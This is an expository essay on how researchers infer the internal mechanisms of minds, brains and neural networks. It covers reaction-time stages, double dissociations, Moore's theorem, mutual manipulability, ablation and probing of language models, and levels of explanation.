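Psychologists have found additive effects in many real tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, which takes longer if the word names a different colour. Stafford and Gurney reported in 2011 that paler colours also slow people down, and that the two effects add up. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, interprets this as two stages, one for discriminating the colour and another for retrieving and saying its name. Stafford and Gurney had argued that a single process could produce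 the same pattern. Sternberg replied that their own simulation was not additive, because the extra time for a conflicting word ranged from 1.00 to 1.77 units across five levels of paleness instead of staying constant.

A stage in this sense is a period of processing, not a place. Sternberg's example is a reader who identifies a letter and then revises the identification based on the neighbouring letters. The revision is a separate stage, but the same component may carry out both stages. Even a perfect division into stages therefore does not show which component carries out each one.

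Additive effects don't prove that there are stages at all. In 1979 the psychologist James McClelland described a cascade, a series of processes that all run at once, each continuously passing partial results to the next. In a simple version, the activation *a* of each process follows the activation of the one before it:

d*a*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = (*a*<sub>i−1</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>)/*τ*<sub>i</sub>

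The constant *τ* determines how slowly a process responds to its input. Suppose three processes have constants of 20, 10 and 100 milliseconds, a steady input begins at time zero, and a response occurs when the last process reaches half of its final level. The response then occurs after 101.5 milliseconds. Raising the first constant to 40 delays it by 21.5 milliseconds, and raising the second to 30 delays it by 21.8. Raising both delays it by 42.9, within half a millisecond of the sum. No experiment on people could detect that discrepancy, so the two effects would appear additive even though no process waits for another to finish.

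McClelland also found that two factors would tend to interact if they affected the rate of the same process. So a cascade undermines the conclusion that one operation ends before the next begins, but not the conclusion that there are two operations. Sternberg makes this point about all the alternatives shown to produce additive effects, since each assumes distinct processes and factors that affect them separately. He adds that the spread of the times can help to choose between the models, because if stages have independent durations, the variances should be additive as well as the means. In 1993, he and Seth Roberts applied such tests to five sets of data and could distinguish the stage models from their rivals.

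### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage from illness, injury or surgery. Unlike an experimenter who ablates a part, they cannot choose the damage. They often reason from test scores alone.

A patient who has lost one ability but kept another shows a single dissociation, which is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different operations. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this pattern to a bad knee that prevents someone from running but not from walking. Both use the same knee, but running demands more of it.

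In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed that when a patient is impaired in one ability but not another, researchers should look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, to form a double dissociation. Davies explains the reasoning in *Double Dissociation*. Suppose patient A, with damage in one place, has trouble recognising things by sight but not by touch. Sight may be the more fragile ability. But if patient B, with damage elsewhere, has trouble with touch but not sight, greater fragility cannot explain both cases. The obvious explanation is that each ability needs something the other does not.

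Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a patient, KT, who could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of irregular words (such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists infer from such cases that people have two routes for reading aloud, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. KT would have lost the first and WB the second.

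Inferring from a double dissociation that two tasks use separate components depends on assumptions that Davies lists. The mind must consist of fairly independent components, all healthy people must have the same ones, and damage must impair or remove components without creating new ones. Even then, a double dissociation can arise from a single shared resource. Suppose that losing a fifth of the resource reduces performance to 60% on one task and 90% on another, while losing four fifths reduces it to 40% and 10%. Two patients with these losses would show opposite patterns. Comparing them on each task can reveal this, because the less damaged patient does better on both. Bullinaria's scores for two patients do not fit that explanation. CAV read more abstract words than PW (55% against 13%) but fewer concrete words (36% against 67%).

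A simulation that David Plaut published in 1995 showed why these observations need not mean that the brain handles concrete and abstract words separately. He used an artificial neural network he had developed with the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. The network takes the letters of a word as input, produces a pattern of features that represents the word's meaning, and uses the meaning to produce the pronunciation. A set of "clean-up" units turns an approximately correct meaning into an exact one. Plaut and Shallice had given abstract words fewer features than concrete ones, and had trained a version of the network on 40 words.

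Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words, whose richer meanings relied more on those units. The network therefore reproduced the double dissociation, although the same units and connections processed every word.

Bullinaria thinks much of the resulting dispute is about the word "module", and would rather drop the word. The letter pathway and the clean-up units do perform different operations, so the double dissociation was a correct sign of a division within the network. But naming the two operations after the two kinds of word would have been a mistake, and someone with only the scores would have had no way to avoid it.

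Plaut also had a more troubling result. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either site could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They repeated the test with a simpler network that linked letters directly to meanings, making 100 damaged copies for each site and each level of damage. At every level, damage to the letter connections left some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more.

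Chance may account for much of this. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports similar results from another network and describes them as the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists who publish the most striking cases they can find are sampling from such tails. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found in 1995 that accidental double dissociations disappear when a network is so large that no single connection matters much. In Malharin and colleagues' network, a word activates at most four letter units, so losing a few connections can matter a great deal.

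In the larger networks, regular words survived damage better than irregular ones, as they did in patient KT. Irregular words survived better only when they had been much more frequent in training, so comparisons between the two should match words for frequency. Networks of this kind therefore have difficulty reproducing patient WB's inability to read invented words. Chater concludes that a double dissociation cannot establish separate components, but that even a single dissociation can rule out whole classes of model. Davies likewise treats double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence, which supports whichever available explanation is best. On this view, Plaut added an explanation that others had overlooked, and the case for two reading routes has to be judged against it.

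### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no number of experiments would eliminate all the wrong explanations of observed behaviour, even for machines far simpler than a brain. His machines have a finite number of internal states and receive one input at a time. The current state alone determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state.

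The theorem is that for any such machine, and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the first. Suppose the longest experiment consists of *n* inputs. A second machine could copy the first up to input *n*, using extra states to count its inputs, and behave differently from the next input onwards. It would give the same results in every experiment already performed, and a longer experiment would expose the difference. However, a machine that counts further could match the first machine's results in that longer experiment too.

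Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. For example, a lamp that switches between on and off at each press of a button needs at least two states. After 1,000 presses, an observer still can't exclude a lamp with 1,001 states that counts the presses and then stays off for good.

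An observer can infer more if they know that the machine has at most *r* states. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, if two states of a machine with *r* states differ in their behaviour, some sequence of *r* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. Two candidate machines with up to *r* states each can be treated as one machine with up to 2*r* states, so if they differ, some sequence of 2*r* − 1 inputs will tell them apart. An observer who can reset the machine and try every sequence of that length will therefore know how it would respond to any input sequence. If the lamp has at most two states, for example, three presses are enough to determine how it would respond to any number of presses.

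This knowledge can take a great many trials to obtain. A machine may work like a combination lock, giving the same output until it receives one particular sequence. With 20 states and two buttons, the sequence can be 19 presses long, which gives 524,288 possible sequences. The machine need not give any sign of partial success, such as the clicks that made Simon's safe easy to open.

The observer also cannot identify the mechanism, because the experiments determine only the smallest machine with the right behaviour, and any number of larger or differently built machines would always behave the same way.

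### Mimicry between theories of the mind

Psychologists encountered this last difficulty in a dispute over mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people take to recognise that two drawings show the same object increases in proportion to the angle by which one has been turned. Some psychologists inferred that people rotate a picture in the mind, while others thought that the mind stores only descriptions, similar to sentences. John Anderson argued in 1978 that psychologists could not determine from behaviour which view was correct.

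A theory of this kind has to specify both a representation and the processes that operate on it, and only the combination predicts behaviour. Suppose that one theory has pictures and a process *P* that changes one picture into another. Let *f* be a rule that translates each picture into its own description, without losing any distinctions. The rival theory can then use the process

*P*′ = *f* ∘ *P* ∘ *f*<sup>−1</sup>

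which means: translate the description back into a picture, apply *P*, and translate the result into a description. Since the descriptions match the pictures at every step, the two theories predict the same responses. The rival's process need not literally contain pictures, because any procedure with the same results will do. For example, a mind that stored an object as a list of coordinates could adjust all of them in small steps, and would also take longer for larger angles.

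Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1979 that a process that mimics another must also match its timing, and that translating between representations takes work. A process that needs a thousand steps where the original needs one is a poor candidate if both must finish in the same fraction of a second. This objection weakens Anderson's argument as a general proof, but it does not help distinguish two processes that are about equally easy to carry out, as they may be for rotation.

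James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that two different processes can even match perfectly in timing. The straight line in Sternberg's experiment looks like evidence that people compare digits serially, one after another. If they made all the comparisons in parallel, independently and each as quickly as before, the total time would depend only on the slowest comparison, and the line would flatten. If comparison times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 38 milliseconds, six parallel comparisons would take 93 milliseconds on average, while six serial ones would take 228. Sternberg's data clearly excluded this independent kind of parallel comparison.

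But suppose that the parallel comparisons share a fixed capacity. With six digits, each comparison runs at a sixth of full speed, so the first to finish takes 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining five then share the capacity, the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average, and so on. The average total is again 228 milliseconds. Under these assumptions, the parallel model matches a serial model that takes the digits in random order, both in the average time and in the whole distribution of times, so more measurements of the same kind could not distinguish the two models.

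### Ways of narrowing the candidates

Experimenters can distinguish serial from parallel processes if they can slow one process without affecting another. When the processes are serial, the delays add up. When they are parallel, the delays do not, because slowing a process that finishes early adds little to the total time. Suppose two processes start together and take 200 and 250 milliseconds, and the response has to wait for both. Slowing the first by 80 milliseconds delays the response by 30, and slowing the second by 40 delays it by 40, but doing both still delays it by only 40. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) applies this reasoning, which engineers use to schedule projects, to tasks that mix serial and parallel processes. Experimenters can then infer part of the order of the processes from reaction times. This assumes that each experimental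 factor affects only one process, which behaviour can support but not guarantee.

Moore's problem is solvable in principle if the system's size is limited, but for most systems of interest the limit is too large to help. A system of 300 parts that can each be on or off has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states. In practice, investigators rely on simplicity, and nobody takes the counting lamp seriously. Fields notes that scientists can still build and test simple models under Moore's theorem, but they can't be certain that a model is complete. Simple hypotheses can also be wrong. Most people would have guessed that a memory search stops when it finds its target, but Sternberg's slopes contradicted this.

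Anderson thought that physiological evidence could settle questions that behaviour could not. He later co-wrote *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, which extends Sternberg's method by combining reaction times with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It estimates how many stages there are and how long each one lasts, and it places the effect of list length in a late stage of comparison and decision. The location of brain damage can also help. Teuber's original definition of a double dissociation required the two patients to have damage in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition. Davies argues that restoring the information about location can make a double dissociation stronger evidence.

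## How is a part shown to contribute to a behaviour?

Investigators with access to a system's parts can change one and see whether the behaviour changes. This gives better evidence than observing behaviour alone, but the result is easy to misread. Stopping someone's heart would stop them from completing a half-written word, yet the heart is not part of the mechanism for completing words. Observing a part's activity can also mislead. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform mental tasks, but they could still perform them without the rise.

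Philosophers call a part constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when its activity helps make up the phenomenon, rather than only causing it, resulting from it or happening alongside it. Neither the heartbeat nor the extra blood flow meets this condition. Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which contains both examples, proposes a test for constitutive relevance.

### Mutual manipulability

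Craver's test, known as mutual manipulability, is the one that could not exclude a quarter of a nerve cell as a component. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the criterion for a whole S and an entity X. X's activity is constitutively relevant to S's behaviour if three conditions hold:

- X is part of S.
- In the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to X's activity changes S's behaviour.
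- In those conditions, some change to S's behaviour changes X's activity.

The second condition counts against blood flow, because preventing the rise in blood flow makes no difference to the task. The third counts against the heart, because it beats whether or not the person is completing words.

The changes also have to be what the philosopher James Woodward calls ideal interventions. Someone who changes one variable to test its effect on a second must not also affect the second by a separate route. For example, a gardener testing whether a fertiliser makes plants grow must not also give the fertilised plants more water.

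Craver based the criterion on three kinds of experiment. The 2021 paper illustrates them with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. ALML is one of the neurons that sense the touch.

An experimenter can remove or silence ALML, then tap the worm's head. If the worm no longer backs up, it needs ALML to respond. An experimenter can also stimulate ALML with an electric current, without touching the worm. If the worm backs up, activity in ALML is enough to set off the rest of the process. Finally, an experimenter can tap the head and measure whether ALML fires as the worm backs up. This shows whether ALML is active when the behaviour occurs normally, which stimulation cannot show.

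Craver presents the three conditions as sufficient for relevance but not necessary. If changing the part never affects the whole and changing the whole never affects the part, the part is irrelevant. If only one of these changes has an effect, the criterion doesn't settle whether the part is relevant. In practice Craver was stricter, and excluded blood flow for failing the second condition alone.

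### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The third condition requires an ideal intervention on the whole, which *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues is impossible. Its example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. These events make up the folding, so the folding cannot change unless at least one of them changes too.

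Suppose that someone touches a leaf to find out whether the folding affects the release of potassium. The touch changes both, and there are three ways in which it might do so:

- The touch causes the folding, which causes the release.
- The touch causes the release, which causes the folding.
- The touch causes each of them by a separate route.

In the first two cases, a whole and its part are cause and effect. Most mechanists reject this because causes must be distinct from their effects, and the release is part of the folding. In the third case, the touch affects the release by a separate route, which Woodward's definition forbids. The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes the leaves fold, so nothing can satisfy the criterion. If the criterion is necessary for relevance, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read it, then no mechanism has any components. If it is only sufficient, it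 doesn't rule out any components, but it can't identify any either.

The objection applies only to interventions on the whole. An experimenter can change a part without changing the whole, so silencing and stimulating parts remain legitimate. Baumgartner and Gebharter also propose a way to identify components despite the objection. They treat the fact that nobody can change the whole without changing the parts as evidence that the parts make up the whole, because that best explains it.

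Craver and colleagues reply by describing the behaviour as a process that leads from an input to an output. For the worm, the input is the tap and the output is the backward movement. An experimenter who taps the head intervenes on the input, which comes before ALML fires and does not include that firing. All three experiments then test ordinary causal claims. Recording tests whether the input affects ALML, stimulation tests whether ALML can produce the output, and silencing tests whether the input needs ALML to produce the output. If the results are positive, ALML lies causally between input and output, and Craver and colleagues claim that this is what constitutive relevance is.

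The paper adds that the part's activity must match across the experiments. Suppose that a neuron fires in rhythmic bursts when the worm backs up, and that an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 pulses per second. Both patterns could be called "activation", but the experimenter has not tested what the neuron normally does. The strength of the activity must also match. Overstimulating ALML can kill it, but no amount of brushing the worm's head with a hair will, so ALML's firing is not part of a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons.

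### The dispute since 2021

Later critics accept that this reply no longer relies on impossible interventions, but they dispute how much of the original idea it keeps. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the reply reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation, the relation that a middle link has to the two ends of a causal chain. Şerban finds that experiments on the action potential establish mediation, which need not be interpreted as a separate relation between parts and wholes. On this view, mechanistic explanations are as good as before, but their power comes from skilful investigation of complicated causal structures.

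Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, consider the loss more serious. Craver wanted to tell good explanations from bad ones by whether they include all and only the relevant parts. The new criterion is explicitly only sufficient for relevance, so a part that fails it might still be relevant. Investigators can therefore no longer exclude blood flow, or anything else, by showing that it fails the criterion.

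They also describe a system that passes all the tests when it should not. Its input can reach its output through either of two parts, P and Q, and its background conditions vary:

| Background | What happens | Successful experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P is always on, and the output needs both P and Q | Silencing P stops the output |
| 2 | P alone can produce the output, but the input does not affect P | Stimulating P produces the output |
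| 3 | The input turns on both P and Q, but the output depends only on Q | P becomes active when the input produces the output |

Each experiment succeeds against one of the backgrounds, and P's activity matches throughout. But the input never affects the output through P. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background fixed, blocking the route through Q, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. This matters in practice as well as in philosophy, because researchers often combine a lesion study from one laboratory with a recording study from another.

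Kistler (2025) takes a middle position in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*. He argues that the experiments provide only causal information, but that this information can concern variables at different levels, such as a worm's movement and a neuron's firing. He proposes that investigators build a separate causal model for each suspected component, then merge the models and add the part-whole relations using what they know about where and when each activity occurs.

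A neuroscientist could silence, stimulate and record from a part under any of these positions. The disagreement matters most when an experiment fails, because the investigator must then decide whether to exclude the part.

### When removing a part makes no difference

Some parts fail one of the tests even though the behaviour depends on them. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle. But the bracket does not change when someone pedals, and stimulating it cannot make the bicycle move. *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* (Povich and Craver, 2017) mentions the walls around the pistons in a car engine, which also stay the same while the engine runs.

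Redundant parts cause the opposite problem, because they are active but removing one has no effect. A person's two kidneys both regulate the concentration of the blood, and if a surgeon removes one, the other makes up for it. In the simplest case, two parts A and B both respond to an input, and the output occurs if at least one of them is active:

| Parts silenced | Does the input produce the output? |
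|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

When either of two parts, A and B, can produce a behaviour without the other, silencing them one at a time has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Adding the two results would also wrongly predict that silencing both parts has no effect. However, stimulating A alone produces the output, and recordings show that A is active whenever the input arrives. When a part passes these two tests but silencing it has no effect, redundancy is a likely explanation.

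A backup that becomes active only after damage is harder to find. Suppose B stays silent unless A fails. Silencing either part alone still has no effect, and recordings from the intact system show no activity in B. B is not a component of the mechanism as it normally works, but it becomes one when A fails. An experimenter who silences A and sees no change is therefore observing a different mechanism from the one in the intact system.

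Causal betweenness at least gives the right answer for the original A and B, since both lie between input and output. Another solution, which Povich and Craver attribute to the philosopher Mark Couch, is to define a component as an insufficient but non-redundant part of a set that is sufficient but unnecessary. A and its connections form such a set, which is sufficient because it can produce the output and unnecessary because B can do so without it. A cannot produce the output alone, but the connections cannot produce it without A, so A counts as a component even though the system can work without it.

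This settles how to classify a redundant part, but researchers still have to find it. A system of 300 parts has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Researchers can rarely test them all, so they need another reason to suspect that particular parts can replace each other.

### Silencing one or both sides of a brain

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment on mice to show how several interventions together can reveal a system's organisation. Li and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a motor area found in both hemispheres, are active in a pattern that predicts which movement the mouse will make. Each side might maintain the pattern by itself, the two sides might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend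 on the other.

When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, they disturbed the pattern, but it recovered quickly afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the delay was over. These results suggest that either side can maintain the pattern and that connections between them allow the intact side to restore the other. If each side worked entirely alone, a silenced side should have had as much trouble recovering when the other was intact as when both were silenced. If each side needed the other to keep going, silencing one should have disrupted both for longer.

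This result goes further than the table for A and B. Silencing both parts of a redundant pair shows that at least one of them has to work, but the recovery after one-sided silencing also shows that the two exchange information. The researchers could see this only because they recorded the activity over time as well as the final movement.

### When temporary and permanent damage disagree

The duration of an intervention can matter as much as its location. Otchy and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of disabling the same brain area in zebra finches, which are small songbirds. Temporarily silencing the area disrupted singing at once. Destroying it also disrupted singing, but the birds later recovered. A researcher who had only silenced the area would probably have concluded that finches need it to sing, while one who had only tested birds long after the damage would have concluded that they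 do not.

The song may recover because the destroyed area normally helps to produce it and other areas take over that role. Alternatively, the area may not produce the song itself but send signals to other areas, and the sudden loss of those signals disrupts them until they adjust. Hu and colleagues favour the second explanation, that the immediate effect came from disrupting circuits further along. Recovery alone is compatible with both. To tell them apart, researchers have to observe the rest of the circuit while it recovers and find out whether other areas take on new operations or return to their old ones.

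We can't assume that either temporary silencing or permanent damage is the more accurate test of what a part contributes. Temporary silencing gives the system little time to reorganise, but it can disturb parts the experimenter did not target. After permanent damage, those disturbances have time to fade, but other parts also have time to take over the lost function.

Artificial networks can compensate for an ablation immediately. Language models contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. By 2024, researchers had found that when they ablated some of these heads, later components partly made up for the loss during the same run, by amounts that varied with the input. This required no learning, because the later components responded differently when they received different activations. So even when every number in a network is available,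 the effect of an ablation depends on both what the ablated part did and how the rest of the network responded.

### Information that a system contains but may not use

Researchers who study neural networks often start by looking for information instead of removing parts. They train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, meaning that it is present in a form the probe can use, but the network itself may not use it.

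The same distinction applies to brains. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision that could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predicted how people categorised the object. A signal can carry information about an object without contributing to behaviour, just as a fingerprint on a light switch shows who pressed it but plays no part in turning on the lamp.

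To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers commonly delete what the probe found and see whether the network gets worse at its task. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, *h*, and a linear probe reads a property from a weighted combination of them. These weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length one, researchers can remove it by replacing *h* with

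*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

The new activations have no component along *w*, so the old probe fails. Researchers tend to conclude that the network needed the information if it also fails, and that it did not need it if it still succeeds.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) shows that both conclusions are unsafe, because deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the information elsewhere in the network. Suppose a network stores the answer *y* twice, as the pair (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe is useless, but a new one can read *y* from the second number. If the rest of the network uses the first number, performance collapses even though the information survives. If it uses the second, performance doesn't change, even though the network may depend entirely on *y*.

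Jiang tested this on small networks trained to keep track of something as they read a sequence. In one task, the network had to say whether it had seen an odd or an even number of ones. After deleting a single direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs across the tasks, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original. On a task about how deeply brackets are nested, the deletion reduced one kind of network's accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could read the depth as well as before. The drop shows that the network was sensitive to the deleted direction, but it doesn't show what the network would do without information about depth.

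A stronger test is to delete one direction, train a new probe, delete the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing or a preset limit is reached. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the result with deleting an equal number of random ones. On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering objects, the information had seemed irrelevant because deleting one direction removed less than 5% of the networks' above-chance accuracy. Repeated deletion showed that the information was important, removing between 78% and 98% of that accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while random deletion removed at most about 4%.

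The test removes only what a linear probe can read, so it can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. In one run, Jiang deleted 23 directions and reduced the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task. The main networks had only four layers with 128 activations each. In two larger pretrained models, repeated deletion also greatly reduced performance on the odd-or-even task, but it often failed to remove all the decodable information.

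### Zeroing a part or swapping its value

The result of an ablation also depends on the value researchers give the ablated part. They often set it to zero to simulate removing it, but the part may never take that value in normal use, and setting it to zero may disrupt the rest of the network.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 for every question, and a later unit multiplies this by 0.4, adding 1 to the score of the correct answer. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the score by 1, so the neuron looks important. Replacing its activation with the one from another question changes nothing, because that value is also 2.5. The score depends on the neuron's constant activation, but that activation carries no information about which question was asked.

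In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a real case like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, measuring the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong options.

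Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The group also passed other common checks. The effects of single neurons added up almost exactly to the effects of larger subsets, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most, because the neurons' values were nearly the same for every question.

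These neurons resemble the bicycle's bottom bracket because the model's performance depends on them, but they hardly respond to what varies, in this case the question. They may well contribute to answering questions in this format, but it would be a mistake to say that they hold the model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. The result comes from one small model and twenty questions, so it doesn't show how often researchers make this mistake, but it does show that comparing the neurons with random ones is not enough to prevent it.

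Swapping values had a large effect in a second set of experiments, on questions that take two steps. One goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they had when the model was asked only for the hero. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying values into random neurons never did. But values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting that answer rather than supplying a particular wrong one.

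Most of the 12 neurons were often unnecessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest successful subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone, much as either A or B could produce the output in the simple example. (Researchers have found similar alternatives among whole circuits.) Yavuz could establish these results only for the 12 neurons in each group, and only for changes made at the last position in the prompt. Even a group of 30 neurons would have more than a billion subsets.

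## What does it mean to explain a system at several levels?

A component that contributes to a behaviour usually has components of its own. A brain region consists of cells, and cells contain channels and other proteins, so an explanation of what a mouse does can run from its movements down to its molecules. Scientists call this explaining a system at several levels. They also use "level" in other senses, and a claim about one kind of level may not hold for another.

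Craver, in *Levels*, separates the meanings with three questions. What kinds of item does the ranking contain? What makes one item higher than another? What puts two items at the same level? Four common meanings give different answers:

| Kind of level | What it ranks | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of science | Kinds of thing, and the sciences that study them | It consists of things from the layer below | Belonging to the same broad kind, such as cells |
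| Levels of size | Objects | It is larger | Being about the same size |
| Levels of analysis | Questions about one system | It is more abstract | Being the same kind of question |
| Levels of mechanism | What a mechanism does and what its components do | It has the other as a component | No general answer |

### Layers of science and levels of size

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Oppenheim and Putnam divided the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. They wanted to know whether one science could eventually explain everything the others explain. They thought it hopeless to explain psychology directly by subatomic physics, but believed it might be possible in steps, with theories about nerve cells explaining the laws of psychology, biochemistry explaining the cells, and atomic physics explaining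 the molecules.

For the chain to work, everything above the bottom layer must divide completely into things from the next layer down. Each layer also needs its own fixed vocabulary, or the explanations can become trivial. Someone could define "Tran" as the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, then explain why water is transparent by saying that all its atoms are Tran.

Real organisms don't divide neatly into these layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives the example of blood, which contains water and vitamins that are not parts of any cell. The sciences don't match the layers one to one either. Anatomists and electrophysiologists both study cells, while neuroscientists study everything from ions to behaviour. Explanations therefore need not pass through the same six layers in order, but nerve cells could still explain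 psychology.

Levels of size are simpler, because sorting objects by size only requires measuring them. But size alone does not determine what can affect what, since things of very different sizes can interact. Craver mentions a five-millimetre louse that attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale. Wimsatt proposes that behaviour is more regular at some sizes than at others, which is a hypothesis about nature that does not follow from ranking things by size.

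### Marr's levels of analysis

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three kinds of question about a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how it is physically built. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) applies these questions to the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem that helps control the eyes. The network converts signals about how fast the eye should move into signals about where it should point.

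At the computational level, the network computes an integral. If the eye starts at position *E*(0) and moves with velocity *v*, its position at time *t* is:

*E*(*t*) = *E*(0) + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *v*(*s*) d*s*

An eye that starts at the centre and turns at 100 degrees per second for a tenth of a second ends up 10 degrees to one side. The network computes an integral because integrating the eye's velocity gives its change in position. A network that computed an unrelated function would not point the eye in the right direction.

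The algorithmic level concerns how the network represents these quantities and what steps it goes through. A digital computer could keep a running total. Another possible algorithm is a feedback loop, in which activity *x* constantly decays but also feeds back to sustain itself:

d*x*/d*t* = *v* − *x*/*τ* + *wx*/*τ*

Here *τ* determines how fast the activity would decay without feedback, and *w* is the strength of the feedback. If *w* is exactly 1, the last two terms cancel. The activity then adds up the velocity signal and stays constant when the signal stops, which holds the eye in place. If *w* is 0.99 and *τ* is 0.1 seconds, the stored position halves about every seven seconds, so the eye drifts back towards the centre.

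The implementational level concerns the system's physical parts. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network for horizontal eye movements appears to lie in two groups of cells in the brainstem. An account at this level describes those cells and how they excite and inhibit one another.

All three descriptions are of the same network. A single nerve cell is a part of the integrator, while the feedback loop describes how the cells work together and "computing an integral" describes what they achieve together. The cells therefore don't cause the algorithm, and the algorithm doesn't cause the computation.

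What a system computes can also depend on its surroundings. Craver points out that a procedure for subtracting can be used to divide, because the logarithm of a quotient is the difference between two logarithms. Suppose a device subtracts 1 from 3 and gets 2. If the numbers stand for base-10 logarithms, the same internal process has divided 1,000 by 10 and got 100. *Marr's three levels* objects that Marr's word "level" combines two different changes of viewpoint, one to finer or coarser detail and the other, as in this example, to a system's function in its context.

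### Levels of mechanism

Craver's main example of levels of mechanism is how rodents remember places. It has four levels:

- An animal finds its way through a maze that it has learned.
- The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, forms a map of the maze.
- Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, grow stronger after certain patterns of activity. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation.
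- NMDA receptors, which are proteins in the receiving cell's membrane, open and let in calcium, which starts the strengthening.

An NMDA receptor opens fully only if the sending cell has released the transmitter glutamate and the receiving cell is already active. This helps explain why synapses between cells that are active together grow stronger. Stronger synapses help the hippocampus store its map, and the map helps the animal navigate.

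At each step down the list, a component of one mechanism is treated as a mechanism with its own components. Activity A is at a lower level of mechanism than activity B if a component of the mechanism for B performs A. The definition doesn't depend on size, though a component can't be larger than the whole it belongs to. An investigator can ask all three of Marr's questions at any of these levels, for example about the hippocampus as a whole or about one synapse.

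The definition gives no way to compare levels across different mechanisms. An NMDA receptor in the hippocampus is much smaller than a muscle cell in the heart, but they belong to different mechanisms and neither is a component of the other, so it makes no sense to ask which is at a higher level or whether they are at the same one. Even a molecule inside the hippocampus is at a lower level only relative to the hippocampal activities it contributes to.

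### Can a whole act on its parts?

Scientists often describe a whole as causing changes in its parts, or the reverse. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) argues that this can't be literally true of levels of mechanism, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and a whole is not distinct from its parts. Similarly, the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say its first half.

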